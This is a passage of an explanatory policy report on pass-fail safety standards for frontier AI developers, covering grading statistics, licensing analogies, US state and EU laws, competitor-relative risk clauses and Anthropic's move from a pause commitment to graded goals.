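If all true scores were equally likely beforehand, there would therefore be about a 53% chance that Google DeepMind, which scored 2.01, has a true score of at least 2.0. For OpenAI, which scored 2.28, the chance would be about 97%.

Under the same assumption, OpenAI's published score would have moved by at least 0.03 about 89% of the time even if its true score had stayed the same, provided the errors in the two editions were independent. Six reviewers served on both panels, so some of their errors probably cancelled out and the true figure may be lower. xAI's fall of 0.52 is much harder to explain by error alone, since independent errors would produce a change that large less than 2% of the time.

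Grading errors are more likely to fail a company that deserves to pass under an every-area rule, because one grade that is too low can be enough. If errors are independent across the six domains, a standard error of 0.15 for the average implies about 0.37 for each domain. With a pass mark of 2.0, a company whose true score is 2.2 in every domain would pass any one domain about 71% of the time, but all six only about 12% of the time. Under the averaging rule, it would pass 91% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing the every-area rule, it would need a true score of about 2.8 in every domain, so a C standard would in practice require slightly more than a B-.

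In return, the every-area rule seldom passes a company that falls short everywhere. A company with a true score of 1.8 in all six domains would pass less than 0.1% of the time, compared with 9% under averaging. The rule is less effective against a company that falls short in only one domain. If that domain's true score is 1.8 and the others are far above the pass mark, the company still passes about 29% of the time.

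### The cost of a wrong verdict

If a published score is off by 0.15, readers' estimates of the company will be off by 0.15, and an investor who relies on it may hold slightly too many or too few shares. With a pass mark, the same error either leaves the verdict unchanged or reverses it. If the verdict decides whether a company may release a model, the company could lose months of sales because of a wrong fail, and a wrong pass could expose the public to a model without adequate safeguards.

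How much a wrong pass matters depends on how sharply risk changes near the pass mark. If risk declines smoothly as scores rise, a company at 1.8 is only slightly more dangerous than one at 2.0, so wrongly passing it adds little risk. But risk sometimes changes abruptly. Two companies may earn similar grades for security even though a skilled team of thieves could steal the model from only one of them.

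A regulator can allow for the difference in costs. Let *p* be the probability that a company truly meets the standard, *W* the cost of wrongly passing a company and *F* the cost of wrongly failing one. Passing it is the better choice when

(1 − *p*) × *W* < *p* × *F*,

which is the same as *p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *F*). If a wrong pass is nine times as costly as a wrong fail, the regulator needs to be 90% sure. With a standard error of 0.15 and the same starting assumption as before, that means a published score of at least 2.19, and Google DeepMind no longer passes. If a wrong pass is 99 times as costly, the company needs about 2.35, and only Anthropic passes.

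An official who sees the score as well as the verdict can tell that 2.01 is a close call and ask for more evidence. An official who sees only "pass" has no reason to ask.

### Is every step the same size?

All of the averages above treat each one-point rise as equally valuable, whether it is from D to C or from B to A on the institute's scale. But the letters only establish an order. In the grading rubric proposed by Alaga and colleagues, for instance, an A means "gold standard" and an F means "substandard", and these descriptions don't show how far apart the two grades are.

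The usual American conversion also gives 0.7 points for moving from F to D-, while every other step earns 0.3 or 0.4. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no safety frameworks, but each got a D- in that domain, which added at least 0.12 to its overall score compared with an F worth zero. If Google DeepMind made clear who has the authority to halt a release, and its exact score in the same domain rose by 0.3 points (the difference between a C and a C+), its overall score would go up by only 0.05.

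The early steps arguably deserve more credit. A company that tests its models for dangerous abilities for the first time may find problems it would otherwise have missed, while further refinements may find fewer. But some measures achieve little until others are in place. The reviewers noted that xAI had set risk thresholds but had no procedure connecting them to decisions about release, which left the thresholds "effectively non-binding". In such a case, adding that procedure could reduce risk more than setting the thresholds did.

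A scale with a natural unit, such as probability, would avoid the problem, because a fall of one percentage point always removes the same amount of risk. The Future of Life Institute quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, asking companies to prove that they can cut the annual risk of losing control of their systems to one in a hundred million. Russell adds that the companies' own estimates run as high as one in three and that they cannot justify these figures.

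The summer 2026 ranking depends little on whether the steps between letter grades are equal. When each company's six letters are arranged from best to worst, Anthropic's best is at least as good as OpenAI's best, its second-best is at least as good as OpenAI's second-best, and so on. The same holds for each neighbouring pair in the ranking except Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Any scale that keeps the letters in order and treats the domains alike would therefore give the same ranking of the letters, apart from that pair. Alibaba Cloud's letters equal or beat Z.ai's in every domain, but Z.ai is 0.01 ahead on the published scores, presumably because the rounding hides some differences.

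It is less certain whether OpenAI got worse between the last two editions. Going by its letter grades, it gained 0.6 points on the part of the scale up to a C and lost 1.3 points above that. The gains would outweigh the losses if each step up to a C counted a little over twice as much as each step above it. A smaller difference in weight might be enough, because OpenAI's published score fell by much less than its letter grades imply.

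Whether a company meets an overall pass mark can also depend on the number assigned to each letter grade. If every reviewer who graded Google DeepMind's existential safety gave it a D, valuing a D at 0.9 instead of 1.0 would lower its overall score from 2.01 to 1.99, and it would fail. A rule that sets a minimum grade in every area does not use these numbers. A D is below a D+ on any scale that keeps the letters in order, so Google DeepMind fails a minimum of D+ on any such scale.

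## What would a pass-fail standard for AI developers require, and does any law contain one?

To enforce a pass mark, a government would need the power to forbid some activity and a test for when to use that power. Reviewers who give a company an F can't stop it from releasing a model. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, but none of them lets officials fail a developer because its models are too dangerous. Officials can fine a developer that hides what it is doing or breaks its own safety framework. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce serious risks, though it leaves them to propose how much risk is acceptable.

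### How a licence works: new drugs

A company can normally sell a product unless a law forbids it, and anyone who objects has to show what is wrong with it. A licence reverses this. American drug approval works roughly as follows:

1. Federal law forbids the sale of any new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it.
2. A company that wants to test a drug on people first sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results. It may begin after 30 days unless the agency orders it to wait.
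3. The company runs and pays for the trials, usually in three phases with growing numbers of patients.
4. It then applies for approval, and has to show that the drug is safe for its intended use and provide "substantial evidence" that it works. The FDA can refuse because the evidence is missing, without proving that the drug is harmful.
5. The agency either approves the drug or sends a letter listing the deficiencies, after which the company can try again.
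6. The agency can later withdraw its approval. In 2023 it did so for Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, because a larger trial had found no benefit.

The system also needs a rule for what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA raised no objection within a set period, initially 60 days. Congress ended this in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe and elsewhere, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Since then, a company has had to wait until the FDA approves the drug.

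The FDA's verdict on a drug is yes or no, but the agency reaches it by weighing graded evidence. It may approve a cancer drug with side effects that it would not accept in a headache pill, so its pass mark is not a fixed level of harm.

A licence for frontier AI would need the same parts, and lawmakers would also have to choose which activity to forbid without one. A drug kept in a laboratory harms almost nobody, but an unreleased AI model may already be doing work inside the company, and thieves can steal it. A licence that covered only public release would not address those risks, while a licence to train would require a decision before anybody could test the finished model.

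### Rules and open-ended standards

Lawmakers also have to decide how precisely to write the test. The legal economist Louis Kaplow analysed this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), where he distinguished rules, whose content lawmakers settle in advance, from standards, whose content a court settles after somebody has acted. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and "do not drive at an unreasonable speed" is a standard.

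A precise rule such as a speed limit costs more to write, because lawmakers have to find out in advance which speeds are dangerous, but less to apply, because drivers can read a sign and police can read a speed gun. If a rule costs an extra *W* to write and saves *s* each time it is applied, it pays for itself after *W* ÷ *s* uses, leaving aside any difference in mistakes. A speed limit reaches that number quickly, but a rule for frontier AI might not. Only thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. If each of them made ten major decisions a year about training or release, a rule that cost an extra $20 million to write and saved $50,000 per decision would take about three years to pay for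 itself, and by then it might be out of date.

Simple rules also lead to predictable mistakes. A 55 mph speed limit penalizes a careful driver who exceeds it on an empty road and permits a reckless one doing 50 in fog. In the same way, a ban on models that score above a certain level on a biology test would block a model with excellent safeguards and allow one that was dangerous in a way the test didn't cover. Kaplow pointed out that these mistakes come from a rule's simplicity, not from writing it in advance. Lawmakers could add exceptions for fog and darkness, but each exception makes the law more work to write and apply.

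A bright line therefore works best when many similar cases arise, when something easy to measure tracks the harm closely, and when people need to know what is allowed before they act. Frontier AI clearly meets only the last condition. Developers spend enormous sums on training and would want to know beforehand whether they could use the resulting model.

An open-ended standard is of little use if courts settle its meaning only after an accident that kills thousands of people. This is another reason to decide before release, but a regulator can do that without a precise rule. For example, a drug cannot be sold without approval, though the test for approval leaves a great deal to expert judgment.

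### The 2023 proposal to license frontier AI

The best-known early case for licensing is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues from universities, research institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They argued that governments needed a process for setting safety standards, a way to see what developers were doing, and a means of enforcement. One option for enforcement was to license the release of the most capable models, and possibly their development. Developers would have to test for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine the model, match their safeguards to the risks they found and keep watching for new ones after release.

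In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate committee for an agency to license models above a certain level of ability, but Congress did not create one.

Altman's support strengthened one of the main objections, that established companies would capture the system. They can afford the lawyers and testing that a licence requires, and a new agency would need to borrow their expertise. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in 2023 that strict licensing would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to build the technology. Supporters reply that a licence limited to frontier models would cover only companies that already spend vast amounts on computing. That answer holds only while dangerous abilities remain expensive to produce. If a small company could obtain them by modifying a freely available model, licensing would not address the danger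 unless it covered that company too.

Critics also said that nobody knew how to measure what the licence was meant to certify. The FDA can count how many patients recover. An AI evaluator can report that a model failed a set of dangerous tasks, but a better prompt or extra training might later enable the model to do them. Supporters can reply that uncertainty should count against the applicant, as it does with drugs. If regulators applied that rule strictly and no developer could supply good enough evidence, the licence would become a ban.

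Companies have sometimes added safeguards without a clear pass or fail result. According to Williams and colleagues, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not yet tell whether the model had crossed a capability threshold, but it applied the stronger safeguards anyway. A regulator could likewise demand more protection when a test result is unclear, though it would still have to decide how much protection was enough.

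### What current laws can fail a developer for

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A developer that left a serious systemic risk untreated would break the Act even if its paperwork were faultless.

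The Act doesn't say how much risk is too much. A Code of Practice finished in July 2025 adds some detail for companies that choose to sign it. Stelling and colleagues note that these companies must give the EU's AI Office safety frameworks that meet specified criteria. Each company sets and explains its own criteria for acceptable risk, and promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges that the model's risk meets those criteria.

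The EU's AI Act sets an open-ended standard. A developer first judges for itself whether it meets the standard, and it doesn't need official permission before release. The European Commission can overrule that judgment and require the developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these enforcement powers begin in August 2026.

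California's SB 53 has a narrower aim. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that it lets companies design their own risk management and government bodies check their claims. Part of its purpose is to gather evidence for later policies. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a large developer faces a penalty if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation, 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a frontier developer "large". Stelling and colleagues say it is still legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework.

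New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster. The act lists ten subjects that a framework must describe in detail, including capability thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and risks from the company's internal use of its models. The state attorney general can seek penalties from a company that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

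One clause of the Act creates a register of large developers. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This makes filing a condition of operating, as a licence would, but the statement covers the company's name, addresses, major owners and contact people. A developer with extremely dangerous models could complete it, and the Act doesn't tell the regulator to refuse statements on safety grounds.

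New York nearly adopted a pass mark for safety. A bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The State Senate's text of the bill as introduced defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a model in certain ways.

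Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, having already agreed on changes with the legislature. She objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law dropped the ban on unreasonably risky deployment. It also replaced the original "safety and security protocol" with a California-style framework, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

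Hochul was complaining about the usual weakness of an open-ended standard. Lawmakers could have addressed it by specifying which risks were unreasonable, but they removed the ban instead. Similarly, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a comparable ban, in 2024 and signed SB 53 the following year.

Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). In the version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result. The auditor sees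 unredacted documents and reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks and transparency. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

This comes close to a public pass or fail, and the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail. But the company still writes the framework that the auditor checks. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that can guide a novice through every step of making a biological weapon. It finds that its new model can manage 80% of the steps, publishes this result honestly and releases the model. A second developer promises to stop at 50% and releases a model that reaches 55%. The second developer has broken its framework, and the attorney general could sue it. The first developer was less careful, but it would be hard to name a violation under any of the three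 state laws. An injured person might still sue it under other laws.

| Law | Grounds for failing a large developer | Can it fail on the substance of safety? | Who sets the acceptable risk? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Failing to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure models or report serious incidents | Yes, without a licence before release | The company first; the Commission can overrule it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
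| California SB 53 | Missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents, breaking its own framework | No | The company | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, plus operating without a disclosure statement | No | The company | $1 million, then $3 million, for the main violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California, plus failing to arrange an annual audit | No | The company | $1 million, then $3 million |

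The state laws set some minimum. A developer would fail if it published an empty document or lied about its tests. The laws also give outsiders facts they could use to argue for a stricter law.

### Amodei's proposal to block risky training

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for frontier AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement, and control over how fast the frontier advances. Under the testing and auditing principle, government agencies or organisations they license would test frontier models for risks in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could then block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an "unacceptable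 risk to the public", according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they are not arbitrary or secret.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published earlier in the year, said the government should be able to "block or deter" the deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The November essay extended that power to training. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compared the earlier plan to aviation regulation and contrasted it with one from OpenAI, in which the evaluator could not block deployment.

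In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Michael Parekh (2026), a technology commentator and former Goldman Sachs analyst, calls the combination of testing and pacing something close to "a license to train". He explains that Amodei considered limiting the computing power used for research, but now prefers that a qualified agency block models that reach capability thresholds without matching safety and security. This would turn the "if-then" commitments in companies' own frameworks into law. A developer could earn permission by improving its safeguards, whereas a limit on computing power would hold back all developers, however careful they were.

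In drug approval, the company has to show that its product is safe. Under Amodei's wording, the government could block a model if it presented an unacceptable risk, so officials might have to prove the danger unless the legislation said otherwise. "Unacceptable risk" is also open-ended, much like the "unreasonable risk" standard that New York removed. Capability thresholds would make it more precise, but someone would have to choose them.

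Critics again worried about regulatory capture. The conservative website The Patriot Post asked in *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) who stood to benefit most from the rules. In National Review, Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Amodei argues that the rules should bind every company because a single defector could put the public at risk even if all the others behaved well. That could be true even if the rules also helped Anthropic. The company's interest is a better reason to keep it from setting the thresholds than to reject thresholds altogether.

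Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own call for shared limits on how capable AI systems become. Parekh notes that they named no government role and no means of enforcement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may do research that improves later models, and has postponed training its next model from November to January. Both steps are voluntary, and no outsider can enforce them.

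Congress had not enacted Amodei's plan by early December. Senate Democrats, who take control in January, say they will make AI a priority, and a draft Senate bill includes a power to block unsafe models. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, who expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation Congress passes. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

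### Fixing the line by tolerable risk

Any agency with the power to refuse would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. One way is to set a risk tolerance first and then work out which safeguards would meet it.

Suppose a regulator will accept a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that a model enables an attack killing more than 1,000 people. Analysts expect ten serious attempts a year by people who would ask the model for help, and estimate that unrestricted help would raise each attempt's chance of success by one percentage point. Without safeguards, the model would add 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 expected attacks a year, which is 10,000 times the tolerance. The developer's safeguards would therefore have to stop 99.99% of the dangerous help. If analysts expected only one attempt a year, 99.9% would be enough.

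The calculation gives a reason for the pass mark, which doesn't change when rivals become careless. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit tolerance makes any later weakening visible. They also recommend a safety margin, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

The inputs are very uncertain, though. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so absolute risk is difficult to quantify, as Williams and colleagues explain. In the example, if the estimated number of attempts is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the share of dangerous help that can be allowed through.

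Companies have done little of this work. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve developers below 25% for defining a risk tolerance. Without a defined tolerance, a company may be unable to show that its thresholds and safeguards are strict enough.

The state laws don't set a complete risk tolerance either. New York's Act, like California's, specifies how severe a catastrophic risk must be but describes its likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". A company's framework must explain its capability thresholds but doesn't have to state a maximum acceptable probability of disaster, so each company can decide whether to set one.

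### Fixing the line by the best practice of peers

A regulator could avoid estimating probabilities by requiring developers to do what careful companies already do. New York's Act moves slightly in this direction by making developers describe how they incorporate "industry consensus best practices".

But consensus and best practice can be far apart. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, the peer ceiling was three times the median score, so a regulator would have to specify which one it meant. The ceiling can also fall when the danger hasn't changed, if the only company to have made a commitment withdraws it, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its commitment to pause.

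American courts faced a similar problem in the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case. Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the two tugs' owners responsible because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. On this view, common practice is evidence of what is feasible, but somebody still has to decide whether it is adequate.

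### Fixing the line by what rivals do

The loosest approach reduces a company's obligations when a competitor behaves badly. Williams and colleagues found explicit or implicit references to marginal risk compared with competitors' models in the frameworks of at least six developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The frameworks date from 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced its own.

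In its version, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI set more conditions. It had to rigorously confirm the rival's conduct, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind said it might adjust its security if publicly available models had similar abilities and weaker security.

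Under Meta's threshold, a model reached the "critical" level only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this might keep two equally dangerous models below that level, because each could replace the other, though Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applied the test.

The reasoning behind these clauses is understandable. If a terrorist can already get the same help elsewhere, one company's costly safeguards may achieve little and may drive customers to a less careful competitor. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk, and other industries use it. European transport regulators, for example, require a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. That baseline keeps standards from falling because the existing systems are already reasonably safe. A clause that lets a company follow the least careful developer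 allows standards to fall.

Williams and colleagues also doubt that companies can make the comparison reliably. A company would have to establish that the rival's model has the dangerous ability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that copying those safeguards would add little risk. Public documents may exaggerate a model's abilities, and competitors may keep some safeguards secret. Commercial pressure may also incline a company to underrate its rivals' precautions.

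Even an accurate comparison wouldn't guarantee that total risk stayed the same. For deliberate misuse, the argument rests on the assumptions that criminals know about the more dangerous model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two assumptions questionable and the third unlikely. When more people use poorly protected models, more are exposed to accidents such as harmful medical advice. If two models each carry an independent 1% chance of a loss-of-control disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%.

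Standards could then fall across the industry in two ways. In a "race to the bottom", one careless company releases a poorly protected model and several others quickly lower their safeguards to keep up. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's slows this down, but the least careful company still determines how far OpenAI may lower them. In the "boiling frog" version, each company accepts an increase in risk that looks small by itself. If every step raised total risk by 5%, risk would double after about 15 steps.

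A company that relied on such a clause might also face lawsuits. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker who develops cancer after working in several asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine owner could truthfully say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would hold all of them liable.

The law does not clearly rule these clauses out. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice appears to let companies compare a model with openly available ones when deciding how well to protect it from theft, but it is less clear whether they may do so for other safeguards.

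## Why did Anthropic replace a fixed line with graded goals?

Anthropic has tried both methods on itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first safety framework from any AI company, set a pass mark for safeguards and committed Anthropic to pausing development if they were not ready for its next models. In February 2026 it withdrew that promise and began publishing safety goals, progress updates and regular assessments of the risk its models pose. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the revision, argues that the fixed line was useful while the company could meet it but did harm once it could not.

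### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy worked much like the "if-then" pairs described earlier. As Williams and Freund of GovAI explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic defined levels of model ability in advance and listed the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each one. It called these lists AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to pause development and deployment until they were.

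ASL-3 came to cover models that could significantly help people who have basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic never clearly defined ASL-4, but people generally understood it to require protecting a model's weights from state-backed thieves.

The policy also had an escape clause. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it. The second version, in October 2024, replaced this with the broader clause described earlier, which a less careful rival could trigger. After that, every commitment was conditional in principle, but the clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to pause as binding. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting this misreading.

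Karnofsky had helped develop the general idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He says a voluntary pause was never the main aim. A company that had publicly said certain safeguards were necessary for safe development would be embarrassed to lack them, so it would hurry to build them. Regulators could later require whatever had worked.

Anthropic moved the line several times before abandoning it. Anthropic (2026) lists the changes on its page of policy updates, along with some early lapses, such as a round of tests that finished three days late and others that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The 2024 version lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and stopped fixing the tests in advance. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards.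 The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change extended this to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that criminals were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it. That may well be right, but a standard doesn't bind a company very tightly if the company can change it in the month it has to meet it.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

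Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026. Its main justification was a collective action problem. If one careful company pauses while the others carry on, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

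| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If required safeguards are not ready | Pause, subject to the escape clause | No general commitment to pause |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Expected at a later level | A recommendation to the industry |
| Future safeguards | Required levels, up to two ahead of current models | Public goals that Anthropic can change |
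| Reporting | Mainly on whether a model met the relevant standard | An overall assessment of risk every three to six months |

Some conditional promises to delay remain. In the current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to hold back a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises to match its competitors' overall protection if all those with such models can make strong safety arguments. "Highly capable" roughly means that a model could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

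The goals appear in the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes them as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress", not as hard commitments. It gives no overall mark and reports only whether it has met, changed or dropped each goal. The Risk Reports come closer to a graded score, because they rate each kind of danger in words such as "low" and "very low". They cover the models Anthropic has released and some it uses only internally, and they must explain why the company believes the benefits justify the risks.

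### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky's best example in favour of a fixed line is ASL-3. To meet it, Anthropic had to make its models resist "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) from users seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Researchers gave priority to classifiers, separate AI systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs, largely because the policy required results. Most of the work was more mundane. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the product without making it slow or expensive, other staff had to handle complaints and requests for exemptions, and partner companies that sold access to the models had to run the same filters. These people had different managers and other priorities, but Karnofsky thinks the published target got them to cooperate. He is unsure whether the result justified all the effort.

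Karnofsky is less satisfied with ASL-3 security. Staff disagreed about whether it required Anthropic to stop its own technically skilled employees from stealing a model. The target was out of reach if it did, and easy otherwise. The company worked hard to limit how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes a very large model harder to copy, and he worries that it neglected ordinary security as a result.

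ASL-4 did not produce the same urgency. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capability thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to stop state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be the same. Staff could try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security a little at a time and hope the deadline never came. He compares a good target to a runner's personal best, because runners go faster when they try to beat that than when they try to break the world record.

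Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would also have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down, which would have badly hurt the company. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities or that its safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made an unreasonable call. The public record fits his account. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it removed that threshold from the policy.

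Finally, he argues that the original design assumed a single line between safe and dangerous, when in practice there are two. Suppose the acceptable chance of a catastrophe is *t* per year, and the evidence is compatible with anything from *L* to *U*. A company can show that the risk is low if *U* < *t*, and that it is high if *L* > *t*. If *t* lies between *L* and *U*, the company can show neither. For example, if *t* is 1 in 100,000 and the evidence allows anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the company is in this grey zone.

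The old policy called for more safeguards as soon as Anthropic could no longer show that risk was low. Persuading rivals and governments to slow down too would take proof of high risk, which might come much later or not at all. When Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused alone at such a point would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff.

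### How far to trust an insider's account

Karnofsky spent a year promoting the change he is defending, and his employer benefits from the extra freedom. Some of his account is still credible because it is awkward for him. He helped design the original approach, and an employee has little to gain by admitting that colleagues felt pressure to reach convenient conclusions about danger.

Karnofsky's explanation of why one target worked and the other failed is harder to check. ASL-3 was easier to reach than ASL-4, but it was also closer in time and much better defined. Staff might have worked harder on ASL-4 if they had known exactly what it required. No similar company kept the old policy for comparison, and only Anthropic's staff can say how they would have behaved without it. One case can show that a pass mark can focus a company's work or distort its judgment, but not how often either happens.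 Anthropic's case may also be unusual, since Karnofsky expects such policies to do little at companies where nobody takes them seriously.

His evidence is also stronger against some pass marks than others. The Roadmap itself contained a pass mark, an automated test that had to beat human experts by a certain date. The pressure he describes arose because the company that would suffer from a pause also judged whether it had to pause. An outside regulator would not suffer from a pause. Anthropic appears to accept this, since its policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough.

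### The objections

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, because they thought that without the pause commitment Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A pause would have been a credible warning that the company thought the danger was serious. There will be less alarm if the company instead publishes a report calling the risk unacceptable and justifying its decision to go ahead.

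Williams and Freund also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Version 3.0 requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the redactions are significant. They suggest some easy commitments Anthropic could have added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain level of ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, was harsher. He wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is.

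Many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so Williams and Freund feared that they would weaken theirs too, without adding Risk Reports or anything similar. Several already had clauses that let them respond to a rival's weaker safeguards. In the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the expert panel accused four companies of "moving the goalposts". Yet Anthropic's overall score on the index hardly changed after it dropped the pause commitment. Improvements elsewhere may have offset the change, or the reviewers may never have given the commitment much credit.

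Williams and Freund came to see the change more favourably after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but in its own view it would then have lost its place at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, but this would have encouraged it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and disclose more. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They also gave it credit for keeping its existing safeguards, for reporting on internal models, and for promising to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost was similar.

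The comparison leaves out a fourth option, which was to replace ASL-4 with a line Anthropic could reach and ask an outsider to judge whether it had done so. Karnofsky would answer that few outsiders are both qualified and independent, and that a company cannot easily rebut an unfair verdict based on confidential evidence.

### How Anthropic has graded itself

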